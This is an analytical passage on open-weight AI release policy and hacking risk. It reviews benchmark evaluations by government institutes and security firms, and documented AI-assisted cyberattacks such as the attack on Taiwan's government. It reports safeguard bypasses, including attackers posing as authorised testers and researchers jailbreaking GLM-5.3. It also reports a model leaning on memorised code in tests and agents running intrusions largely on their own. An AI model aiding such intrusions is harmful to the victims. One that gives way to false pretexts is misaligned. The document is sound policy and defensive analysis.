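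Even a clear warning can lead people to want more AI. *Will there be warning shots?* (If Anyone Builds It) imagines companies responding to an AI-assisted bioweapon by asking for permission to build better defences faster. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports a similar response to the Hugging Face hack: within days, dozens of companies led by Nvidia formed an alliance to build open-source AI tools for cyber defence. This is imperfect evidence about open weights, since closed models carried out the attack. The same companies would find it harder to turn an attack with an open model to their advantage.

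### People who never agreed

Alexander's response to the future victims of criminals who use open models is "RIP them". Özcan and colleagues take the opposite view, arguing that each new open model is "another uncontrolled experiment on the public" unless safeguards and standards improve substantially. A patient whose operation is cancelled because of a hack may never have used an AI model or agreed to the risks of releasing one.

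The complaint is stronger against a plan that relies on disasters to change policy. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* rejects hoping for the events that safety advocates are trying to prevent. *Warning shots*, a separate essay, asks readers to imagine telling the public that experts knew of the danger but thought people too stupid to understand it until some of them had died. Alexander's plan depends on other people's losses to persuade governments, although he isn't hoping for a disaster and wants advocates to publish their warnings.

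A defender of the plan could answer that no society asks everyone's permission before imposing a risk. Drivers endanger pedestrians who never agreed, and voters let their representatives decide which dangers are tolerable. Withholding a model also puts people at risk without their consent. antirez points out that volunteer open-source maintainers outside the special access programmes cannot find all their security bugs, while attackers can obtain strong models or train open ones to hack.

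The driving comparison only partly supports open weights, however. Drivers need licences and insurance, and an injured pedestrian can usually find someone to sue, whereas the victim of a hacker using a downloaded model may find nobody. Artzi sees value in having a liable party to turn to, as Hugging Face did when it asked for $100 million after the OpenAI hack. Alexander expects lawsuits after hacks with open models too, but against the hacked companies for failing to protect their systems. That would leave much of the cost with the attack's victims. A compensation fund would partly answer this objection, but his essay doesn't propose one.

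Large total benefits are not enough to justify release when they go mainly to users and developers and the losses fall on people who did not consent. Lack of consent doesn't by itself make release wrong, because every available policy exposes somebody to risks they didn't agree to.

### A harsher rule later

Alexander predicts that a severe hack will cause a panic and a ban on open weights. Özcan and colleagues warn that a single misuse could end openness altogether. People who value open weights therefore have a reason to support a modest rule now, since it might prevent a sweeping one later.

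In *AI #179 Part 2*, Zvi agrees with Alexander that smaller disasters will probably come before the worst ones. He is less hopeful about the response, which he expects only after a catastrophe, or at least after people get hurt. Governments would then have to deal with dangerous models already on private computers, and he fears they would do so through mass surveillance or worse. He thinks everyone would have been freer if the developer had never released the model.

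His scenario involves AI much more capable than today's. After an ordinary billion-dollar hack, governments would be more likely to ban new releases than to surveil every computer, but even a ban would be hard to reverse once the panic had passed.

However, early rules are not always mild or careful. The June 2026 order against Fable 5 cut off every customer before any known disaster. Waiting can also produce better laws. During debate over SB 1047, a proposed Californian AI law, the policy writer Dean Ball argued in Hyperdimensional's *The Timing of AI Regulation* that clearer evidence of catastrophic risk would allow a more precise bill. A Lawfare article on AI risk counters that regulators in other fields have long had to act without exact numbers, and that waiting for precise estimates of catastrophic risk is an extreme position.

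Ball's condition now looks closer to being met. In July 2026, Zvi quoted him as saying that many of the risks behind SB 1047 were "manifestly happening in the real world". That doesn't commit Ball to supporting restrictions on open weights, but it weakens the argument that the danger is too speculative to write a sensible law.

Governments could also prepare rules now and bring them into force only after an agreed trigger is met. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that pauses and limits on deployment may become politically possible only after an incident. In a crisis, governments often adopt policies that somebody has already written. Preparing them in advance wouldn't require the public fight that Alexander wants to avoid, and it would reduce the risk of passing a bad law in a hurry.

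### What governments did after earlier incidents

Whether governments react strongly to disasters depends on what counts as a reaction. Five days after WannaCry, members of Congress introduced a bill on when US agencies should tell software makers about the flaws they find, but it never became law. The White House published its own rules in November 2017, which still let agencies keep some flaws secret. In April 2018 Britain's health department announced £150 million over three years to improve cybersecurity in the National Health Service.

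The attack on Colonial Pipeline brought a faster response. The company paid a $4.4 million ransom, but the fuel shortages made the attack a national problem. President Biden signed an order on federal cybersecurity five days after the attack, although officials had been working on it since an earlier hack. Within three weeks, the Transportation Security Administration replaced its voluntary cybersecurity guidance for pipelines with its first mandatory rules. In March 2022, Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious attacks, but the agency responsible for writing the detailed rules missed its October 2025 deadline.

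According to Zvi, the Hugging Face hack led to two bills within about two weeks of becoming public. The FRONTIER Act would require safety plans and incident reports from leading developers and create an emergency shutdown power. The AI Kill Switch Act would require large providers to be able to cut off a model, with fines of around $20 million a day. It exempts open-weight models, which nobody can switch off. Yet when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, visited Congress around that time, he told reporters the hack had "not really" come up. House Democrats later sent OpenAI and Anthropic detailed questions about their security incidents.

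| Event | Main US response | Time taken | Did it restrict the attackers' tools? |
|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, 2017 | Published rules on disclosing software flaws | Six months | No, agencies could still keep exploits |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Compulsory security rules for pipelines | Under three weeks | No, the rules applied to potential victims |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Two bills in Congress | About two weeks | Not yet, and one bill exempts open weights |

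Governments can move fast, as Alexander says, but after WannaCry and Colonial Pipeline they mostly told potential victims to protect themselves better. His plan depends on governments restricting publication of the tool used in an attack, which is a much less common response and did not follow either incident.

His other examples are also mixed. COVID-19 led to drastic emergency measures, but *Warning shots for AI existential risk* points out that governments have since done surprisingly little to prevent another pandemic, despite an estimated 15 to 35 million extra deaths. The launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957 hurt nobody, yet according to *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, Congress passed a major education law within a year, and the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled by 1959. Sputnik shows that a shock can change policy quickly, but also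 that a country may respond to a frightening technology by building more of it.

### Whether early action would fail

A campaign for an outright ban would probably struggle in the United States. Hundreds of companies had signed the July letter, and parts of the government were also friendly to open weights. According to Zvi's *AI #181*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent welcomed Meta's release of an open model in August as a win for American innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly met several developers to discuss helping American open models catch up with Chinese ones.

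Yet the same government restricted AI models before any disaster, which shows that officials sometimes act on a forecast. Besides the order against Fable 5, it asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. *Are frontier models really too dangerous?* cites reports that OpenAI agreed to offer the model at first only to a small group of business customers. In August the White House was also planning to extend its testing framework to open-weight models once they reached the frontier. None of these measures amounts to a ban on open weights, and the order and the request affected companies that could comply by changing a setting on their own servers.

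*Warning shots* cites nuclear weapons as a precedent, arguing that governments understood the weapons' power before any had exploded. The comparison fits AI that might kill everyone, including politicians, better than it fits hacks that mostly cost other people money. Those governments also went on to build the bombs, so it isn't obvious that their early understanding led to restraint.

If security officials drive the restrictions, advocates may have less influence than Alexander assumes, and less to lose by speaking up. Open releases could also end without a campaign or a disaster. *Open Weight Durability* (2026) argues that strong open models don't earn back their training costs, and that a Chinese developer would be unlikely to publish the weights of a model that beat Claude or GPT. That would support Alexander's advice not to waste effort on a ban, though an end to new releases wouldn't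 affect copies already released.

Opinion polls suggest that the public is more cautious than the industry. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of US adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, while 9% preferred the fastest possible progress. The Pew Research Center found that 58% worried more that government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% worried more that it would go too far. These answers suggest that many people would accept some precautions before a disaster happens.

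The survey answers are weaker evidence about open weights, because neither question mentioned releasing model weights or asked how many severe hacks people would tolerate in exchange for private, permanent access to AI. Supporting safety rules in a survey is also easier than accepting a particular loss. A voter could sincerely want slower, safer AI and still be furious when the government bans a model she runs on her own computer.

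## How much hacking capability open weights add

Alexander's case for waiting assumes that open models will stay about six months behind closed ones. Government institutes and companies have tested that assumption repeatedly since July 2026, and their tests give good figures for how capable the open models are. Estimating what a release adds for attackers also requires accounting for the other models, ordinary hacking tools and skills they already had.

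### The marginal-risk method

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out a six-step method for this comparison in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). It is meant to stop people from counting everything an open model can do as a danger its release created. Suppose, for example, that a criminal gang uses GLM-5.3 to break into companies through their employees' web browsers.

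The analyst starts by specifying the threat, including who attacks and how. Writing a convincing fake email and writing an exploit take different skills and call for different defences, so "hackers will misuse AI" is too vague. In the example, the gang studies a security update for Chrome, works out which flaw it fixes, and writes an exploit to use on people who have not installed the update.

The analyst next considers the existing risk, which is how often such attacks would succeed if nobody had released the model. Skilled people already write browser exploits, criminals can buy them, and GLM-5.2 was already available. The analyst then lists existing defences. For instance, Chrome updates itself, and its sandbox keeps a hacked web page from reaching the rest of the computer.

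The analyst estimates the added risk only at the fourth step, by comparing what the gang can do with the new model to what it could do with the best alternative. Fifth, the analyst judges how easily defenders could deal with the increase. Faster exploit writing matters less if nearly everyone's browser updates within hours. Finally, the analyst states the assumptions behind the estimate, so that readers who disagree can see where they disagree. An important assumption here would be that the gang can't get the same help from a closed model.

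Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to earlier research on several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks. They concluded that the research was insufficient to show how much risk open models added.

Much of the disagreement about open weights comes from what people compare them with in the fourth step. GLM-5.3 adds a lot of capability for a gang that would otherwise have no AI, and less for one that already runs GLM-5.2. The comparison with closed models is harder because they are more capable but their developers monitor them. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds most cybercriminals back, and that private AI agents could help them with many tasks at once, from breaking in to spreading through a victim's network. If so, a gang may prefer a weaker model that nobody monitors to a stronger one whose developer can ban the gang.

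### Small additions that accumulate

The main objection to the method is the *International AI Safety Report*'s warning that many small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each new open model lets attackers succeed 10% more often than the last. No single release looks alarming, but after seven releases attackers succeed almost twice as often.

The method is still useful, but the objection means that the right baseline depends on who is deciding. A developer choosing whether to publish one model cannot withdraw everybody else's, so the best model already available is a fair comparison. A government writing a rule for all developers can affect the whole series of releases, so it should compare the world with and without them.

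How much a release adds to attackers' capability also depends on what is released soon after. The weights of Kimi K3 were due only about a month before Z.ai published those of the more capable GLM-5.3. If Moonshot had held K3 back, attackers would have had to wait only that long for something better. Each company could truthfully say that the other's release limited the effect of holding back its own, and attackers would still end up with the stronger model.

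### The lag in July 2026

UK AISI measured the capability lag with two kinds of test. The first used 70 narrow tasks in areas such as exploiting flaws, attacking websites, breaking codes and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). Eighteen of the tasks suit a technical person with little security experience, and eight normally take an expert with at least ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per attempt.

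GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The other test, "The Last Ones", was a simulated attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack takes 32 steps that each depend on earlier ones, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. Overall, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months before GLM-5.2.

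UK AISI therefore estimated the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. It considers the network result weaker evidence than the narrow-task results, because it has fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks to test on. It also cannot tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of what it was doing in a long task.

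CAISI reached a similar figure with a different method. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) combined results from several benchmarks using item response theory, a statistical method that places the ability of models and the difficulty of tasks on one scale, so that models that took different tests can be compared. An extra 400 points on CAISI's scale multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise an even chance to about 91%. GLM-5.2 scored close to Opus 4.6, which is four months older.

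The best closed models were well ahead in the same assessment. Its ExploitBench benchmark covers 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs programs embedded in web pages. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns points for the stages it reaches, from crashing the program to running any commands the attacker likes (arbitrary code execution). GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the points, GPT-5.5 40.7% and Mythos Preview 57.2%. On CAISI's harder hacking puzzles, the models scored 39.3%, 70.5% and 65.6%, in the same order.

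The security company Irregular ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and found the same weakness in long attacks. According to Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), the model solved three difficult short tasks but none of the multi-stage attacks in a suite called CyScenarioBench, though it often completed the opening stages. Irregular thought the model had technical depth comparable to that of Opus 4.6 but was less reliable.

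### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Kimi K3 did better at long attacks. In a joint test by UK AISI and CAISI, it reached step 17 of the 32-step attack "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. That run was exceptional, since the other nine averaged only about step 15, but an attacker may need only one success. If each attempt had an independent one-in-ten chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. The two best publicly released closed models completed the attack in six and seven of ten attempts.

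K3 was weaker at building exploits. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, but never achieved arbitrary code execution, which the most capable models achieved on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports the first verified success by an open-weight model on CyScenarioBench. However, K3 solved none of the tasks in FrontierCyber, Irregular's suite of open-ended research on real software.

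GLM-5.3 closed much of the gap in exploit building weeks later. Z.ai had trained it for security work by having it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai reported that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, higher than Anthropic's Fable 5.

Japan's AI Safety Institute first got the opposite result, with GLM-5.3 scoring well below GLM-5.2. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report on the evaluation, gives their initial ExploitBench averages as 0.61 and 2.80 points out of 16. The institute's records showed that GLM-5.3 had never submitted an exploit for marking on 32 of the 41 tasks. The institute then changed three settings, which mainly affected whether the model had access to its own earlier reasoning. GLM-5.3's average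 rose to 8.34 and GLM-5.2's to 3.37.

With the new settings, GLM-5.3 also beat the closed model Claude Opus 4.8, which averaged 5.22. GLM-5.3 reached the highest level of exploit on eight flaws, compared with one for Opus 4.8 and none for GLM-5.2. The institute published the new figures four weeks after it reported, on 2 October, that advanced exploit-building had spread to open-weight models to a limited extent.

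These results illustrate the accumulation that the *International AI Safety Report* warned about. K3 scored eight percentage points higher than GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, which could seem like a small gain. But by the end of August the best open model could score 52% (with the Japanese result converted to a percentage), more than double GLM-5.2's score in June.

The most alarming assessment, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the model significantly increases what malicious hackers can do. GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 12% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). The counts were 50 and 56 successes out of 410, according to *GLM-5.3*, an article on the blog of the hosting company Donweb.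 That difference is small enough to be chance.

Fasano and colleagues also used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic's commercial interest in discouraging open weights is a reason for caution here, although it has little reason to exaggerate how close a free rival has come to its own product. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that defenders can use GLM-5.3's abilities too.

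Testers that don't sell closed models support the main finding about capability. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for security tasks so far and estimated that it trailed the leading American systems by about four months. CAISI gave the model about 9.8 points out of 16 on ExploitBench, which was higher than the Japanese figure, partly because CAISI counted the best of three attempts at each flaw. Z.ai's own figure was about 8.7.

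Irregular found a larger gap in its October tests. GLM-5.3 refused none of the 13 multi-stage attacks and completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a similar but not identical test. GLM-5.3 had come close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits, but the newest closed models were well ahead at carrying out whole attacks.

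### Why estimates of the lag differ

The research group Epoch AI combines about fifteen security benchmarks, most of them about building exploits, into one index. It estimates that open-weight models lag by six to seven months in hacking. For general ability, it found that the lag has averaged only four months since January 2026.

| Tester and test | Open model | Closed model for comparison | Lag |
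|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| UK AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, combined benchmarks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, September assessment | GLM-5.3 | Leading US systems | About 4 months |
| Anthropic, exploit building | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview | 4 to 5 months, from release dates |
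| Irregular, first multi-stage success | Kimi K3 | GPT-5.2 | About 7 months, from release dates |
| Epoch AI, security index | Best open models | Best closed models | 6 to 7 months |

Most of the variation in the estimates comes from the kind of task. Open models catch up sooner on short problems than on attacks that take many dependent steps. Irregular thinks the remaining gap is less about security knowledge than about staying on course through setbacks. The shorter estimates are therefore more relevant to criminals who direct a model one step at a time, and the longer ones to attacks carried out without human help.

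The date of comparison also matters, because closed models don't improve at a steady rate. In Epoch AI's index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend. An open model released soon afterwards could match an older closed model after the usual delay and still be far behind the new leader. UK AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its figures whether open models would repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.3 came close to repeating that jump in exploit building within five months.

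*How far behind are open models?* describes two ways to measure how far open models lag behind closed ones. One is to find the older closed model that a new open model matches, and the other is to estimate when an open model will match today's best closed model. Defenders need the second figure to know how long they have left, but it is a forecast. The analysis adds that the first model to pass a given score often does so partly by luck. If testers try more closed models than open ones, a closed model is more likely to get an early lucky result, which makes the lag look longer than it is.

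Small details of a test can also change the score. Testers have scored GLM-5.2 at 17.5%, 21.0%, 21.4% and 24% on ExploitBench. The first two scores came from the same institute, before and after it changed its settings. A difference of a few points between models therefore means little unless the same people tested both in the same way.

### What the tests leave out

UK AISI's simulated network has no security staff monitoring it, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. The attacker starts with access to the network, and the designers made sure there is a way through. These conditions make the attack easier than one on a well-run company, where a clumsy first attempt might alert the defenders and end the operation. UK AISI and CAISI conclude only that K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once somebody has given it a way in.

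But criminals can choose their victims, and a model that fails against a bank may still succeed against a hospital or small supplier with old software, the kind of target that WannaCry hit. Because the tests have no defenders, they overstate the danger to well-protected organisations much more than the danger to poorly protected ones.

ExploitBench runs V8 by itself, so a successful exploit would still have to escape Chrome's sandbox to take over a computer. Because the model doesn't have to find the flaw, the test is a fairly realistic imitation of attacks that follow a published patch, like the browser example above, but a poor measure of the ability to find zero-days.

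What models remember from training can also skew tests of how well they find flaws. Irregular tested GLM-5.3 by planting flaws in open-source programs and asking the model to find them. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that code the model remembered from training contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original program can spot a planted flaw by comparing the two versions, but this wouldn't reveal an undiscovered flaw already in the original. In some runs, though, the remembered code only confirmed what the model had already found, and closed models behaved in the same way. Tests like this probably overstate how well all the models find new flaws, but correcting for that may not much change the estimated lag of open models behind closed ones.

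Other omissions make the models look weaker than they are. UK AISI did not try to maximize the open models' performance, and its token limits stopped attempts that a patient attacker could have continued. Japan's institute warned that a poor result under one set of conditions does not prove that a model lacks an ability, because attackers can change the model's tools and instructions. Its own first score for GLM-5.3 was an example of such a result.

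Attackers can also use several models together. Lebovic (2026) tested open models on ten simulated break-ins. DeepSeek V4-Pro was weaker than GLM-5.1 by itself, but it approached the problems differently, and together they could find and exploit more flaws. Tests of one model at a time don't measure this, and they also leave out the human hacker, who could get a stalled model moving again or take over a step it cannot do.

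Refusals made little difference to the results. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 declined most of 30 requests that stated a criminal purpose, but helped with all ten exploit-building tasks when the requests didn't mention a crime. UK AISI could usually overcome DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again. CAISI did not test copies with the trained refusals removed, but those copies could only have been more willing to help.

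A more important problem is that CAISI, to measure the closed models' full ability, turned off filters that ordinary customers cannot turn off. The lag therefore compares open models with versions of closed models that few criminals can use. A gang choosing between GLM-5.3 and the public version of Claude might find GLM-5.3 more useful, even though the unfiltered Claude is more capable. In this respect, the lag understates how valuable open weights are to attackers.

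None of these tests measured uplift directly. Researchers could do so by giving two similar groups of hackers the same target, letting only one group use the new model, and allowing the other every existing tool. A model that builds an exploit for $17 adds little for a team that could already build one in an afternoon, but a lot for people who could never have done so. Without such experiments, the fourth step of the marginal-risk method depends on judgement. The test scores suggest that GLM-5.3 adds most for moderately skilled attackers who want to use recently patched flaws against organisations that are slow to install updates.

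### Who can afford to run the largest models

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued in April 2026 that hardware costs limit who can run the largest open models. Anyone can download the weights, but few people own computers with enough memory to run them.

This is true of computers that people own. One of Nvidia's H200 data-centre chips holds 141 gigabytes, so GLM-5.3, at about 750 gigabytes, would fit on six. In practice the model needs a standard server with eight, which costs several hundred thousand dollars. Kimi K3 would need about 20 of these chips. It uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, which saves computation but not memory, because the rest have to be ready for the next token.

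However, attackers can rent chips by the hour instead of buying them. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on cloud servers, which are available to anyone with a valid means of payment. At an assumed $4 per chip per hour, an eight-chip server costs $32 an hour. The Japanese institute's run of GLM-5.3 on all 41 ExploitBench flaws took about 74 hours, so it would have cost roughly $2,400 on such a server, or $58 per flaw. Working on several flaws at once would reduce the cost. This is a minor expense for a gang hoping for anything like the $4.4 million that Colonial Pipeline paid.

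Paying a hosting company per token is even cheaper. The same 41 tasks cost $679 at advertised prices, or about $16.57 each, according to 日本時事新聞.

| Work | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt at the simulated network, 100 million tokens | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: $46; DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 |
| A narrow task that both models always solved | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
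| A narrow task that both models always solved | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 |

Lambert could still be partly right despite these prices, because the cheapest way to use a model, through a hosting company, is also the least private. A rented server is more private, but it costs more and usually leaves a payment record. Criminals can avoid both problems by breaking into somebody else's cloud account and running the model there, as Japan's institute notes some already have, though this takes some skill. Cost is also a bigger obstacle to running thousands of attacks at once than to running one.

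Lambert's argument is therefore strongest for people with little money or skill who want to run the largest models privately. It barely applies to organised criminals and does not apply to governments. It also weakens as smaller models improve. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, which has 320 billion parameters, less than half as many as GLM-5.3, and fits on three H200 chips at one byte per parameter. According to a September 2026 article on the French news site Le Fil IA, Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 Flash could build a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

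## What attackers have done with AI models so far

Attackers have used AI for espionage, theft and extortion, and by 2026 some were letting it run most of an operation. No investigator has publicly traced a severe incident to an open-weight model. The best-documented attacks involve closed models, partly because their developers can see how customers use them.

### From a capable model to a severe incident

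To cause a severe incident, an attacker needs a working exploit, but also has to choose a target, get in, spread to other computers and do damage, such as stealing data or stopping a service. Criminals also have to get paid. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives the most detailed account of how attackers have used AI in these steps. It covers operations the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026.

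People usually chose the targets, while AI searched the internet for exposed systems and gathered information about them. AI also helped attackers get in by running fake login campaigns, testing stolen passwords and writing exploits. Once inside, it collected more passwords and moved between machines. In one case, criminals went from one stolen access key to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Most of the damage was data theft, and AI did much of the copying and sorting.

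AI helped attackers least with making money from their attacks. One criminal used it while developing an online shop for stolen payment cards, but people still decided how to profit from what they had stolen. Anthropic concludes that AI makes attacks cheaper without making each one much more profitable. If so, attackers should first target more victims who were previously not worth the effort, and very large attacks may increase later or not at all.

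The amount of work AI does in an attack is also a poor predictor of the harm. In several of the most serious breaches Anthropic found, a person directed every step.

### Attacks with closed models

In September 2025, Chinese state-backed hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against 30 organisations. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* lists technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies among the targets. Anthropic disclosed the campaign that November and estimated that Claude had automated 80–90% of it, according to Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025). Axios adds that state hackers were already very successful without AI. China, for example, had kept access to large parts of America's critical infrastructure for years.

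Anthropic's 2026 cases show similar methods in the hands of criminals and individuals as well as governments. All the attackers below used Claude.

| Attacker | Targets | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking espionage group | More than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and Europe | Stole drone software, officials' email and over 300,000 identity records |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective | Software suppliers, an airline, an energy company and others | Took over a terabyte from one victim and data on about 200 client organisations from another |
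| Chinese-speaking group that included two students | About 50 organisations in several countries | Stole student and citizen records, and found unknown flaws in a security product |
| One French-speaking activist | 42 organisations linked to European politics | Got into at least 14 and published a database for looking up a movement's supporters |
| Russian-speaking criminal | Hotel-booking and finance companies, then about 30 AI companies | Took 26 gigabytes from one victim and sought $1.5–2.5 million for it |

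The French-speaking activist's case is the clearest example of uplift, since one person did work that would previously have needed a team. Nobody knows, though, what the same person would have managed without Claude. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common such attacks are.

None of the attackers relied on an entirely new technique. They used stolen passwords, unpatched equipment and fake messages, as hackers did before AI, but they could work faster and attack many victims at once. They also managed without Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, on which the company found no malicious hacking.

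A less skilled hacker had similar success. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. His instructions were often vague, and Claude worked out which services to examine, what flaws they might have and how to use them. He carelessly edited his CV on the hacked server he used to launch his attacks. Uren thinks the hacker could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model he could run himself. That is plausible for routine hacking, but Uren's judgement isn't evidence that anyone has done it.

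### Attacks with open-weight models

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, documented an attack in which it could identify the open-weight model used. A Chinese-speaking hacker in Zhuhai, China, used DeepSeek with Hermes Agent, an open-source framework that lets a model operate a computer and work through a task on its own. In a session on 7 May 2026, DeepSeek failed to break into one kind of software, then searched for a better target and chose a program with 25,209 exposed installations in China. It sampled about 100 of them and found three running vulnerable versions, but broke into none of the three because the pages it needed required a login.

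The same hacker did better by hand, stealing data from three organisations and running commands on 11 systems. Unit 42 thinks DeepSeek came close to succeeding, and would have succeeded against targets with weaker settings. Although DeepSeek's search failed, Unit 42 estimates that it did hundreds of hours' worth of target analysis in minutes.

The hacker in Zhuhai sent requests to DeepSeek's own servers, where the company could have monitored and blocked them, rather than running a private copy of the model. A closed model with equally lax safeguards would have been just as useful to the hacker, so this attack is better evidence that weak safeguards are dangerous than that released weights are.

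The Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 reports much wider use of open models. According to NDTV, the firm says hacking groups affiliated with the Chinese state more than doubled their attacks after they began giving routine work to AI, mostly DeepSeek and other open models. One group, Grimfengxi, had DeepSeek write exploits. Another, Teleboyi, used it to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains. A third, Huapi, attacked a Taiwanese company's email system with a Chinese model that was probably DeepSeek.

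TeamT5 based this finding on scripts and logs it had obtained, and it could not always tell which model the hackers had used. The doubling in attacks is relative to the same groups' earlier activity, so new orders or extra staff could explain part of it. Many of the attacks may also have done little damage.

By late August, TeamT5 had recorded no attacks using Kimi K3, which its researchers thought was too expensive for hackers to run. This gives some support to Lambert's argument about hardware costs, even for state-backed groups. But K3's weights had been available for only about a month.

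### The attack on Taiwan's government

The best-known attack linked to open models took place over four days in early July 2026. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) reports that a team of up to eight AI agents mapped 21 Taiwanese government systems, compromised at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* reports that the agents then reached the national nuclear safety agency and seven energy companies. The Israeli security firm Dream published the first account on 12 August. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the attack the next day and said the affected units had dealt with it, but its statement did not mention China, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

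Lee notes that Dream could not determine which model the attackers had used. Early coverage in CyberScoop and TechRadar attributed the attack to open-source models. The attackers did use open-source agent frameworks, Hermes Agent and OpenClaw, but these can also run closed models. TechRadar counted eight open-source models, probably because it confused models with agents, several of which can run on one model.

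The attackers got past the model's safeguards by calling the operation an authorised security test. This slightly suggests that they weren't using a private copy with its refusals removed, because they wouldn't have needed to lie to it. They could still have used either an unmodified open model or a closed one.

Reports also differ on how much the AI did alone. Dream called the attack near-autonomous, while Taiwanese officials described a "hybrid approach", according to Liu's *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan*. Kevin Surace, who runs the security company TokenCore, told SC Media that people still selected the targets, set the objectives and assembled the software. The attack is good evidence that AI agents can do most of the work of breaking into a government, but it provides little evidence about open weights until somebody identifies the model.

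### How investigators find out which model attackers used

The developer of a closed model may have records of things outside investigators miss. In July 2026 Microsoft described a method of stealing data through hotel Wi-Fi that the Russian-speaking group in Anthropic's report had used. Anthropic could also report what the group had asked Claude to do. When attackers run an open model privately, its developer has no such records, so investigators have to look for evidence elsewhere.

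| Case | Model | How the AI use came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese espionage campaign, 2025 | Claude | Anthropic monitored its own service |
| Five attackers in Anthropic's 2026 report | Claude | Anthropic monitored its own service |
| Hacker in Addis Ababa | Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | Researchers received a copy of his files |
| Hacker in Zhuhai | DeepSeek | The AI agent put the hacker's files online by mistake |
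| Chinese state groups | Mostly DeepSeek | TeamT5 obtained scripts and logs |
| Taiwan's government | Unknown | Dream studied the agents' software |

The developers of the open models did not report any of the attacks that used them. Lee says the companies behind Chinese models don't disclose criminal use of their products, even though they could monitor people who use the models on the companies' own servers. The hacker in Zhuhai deleted exploit files and limited stored chats, and Unit 42 saw the operation only because the AI agent had shared the whole home directory over the internet.

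This makes the number of known cases a bad measure of how often attackers use each kind of model. Suppose attackers carried out 100 attacks with closed models and 100 with open ones. If investigators identified the model in half of the first group but only one in twenty of the second, the public would hear of 50 attacks with closed models and five with open ones, and closed models would appear ten times as dangerous even though attackers had used both equally often.

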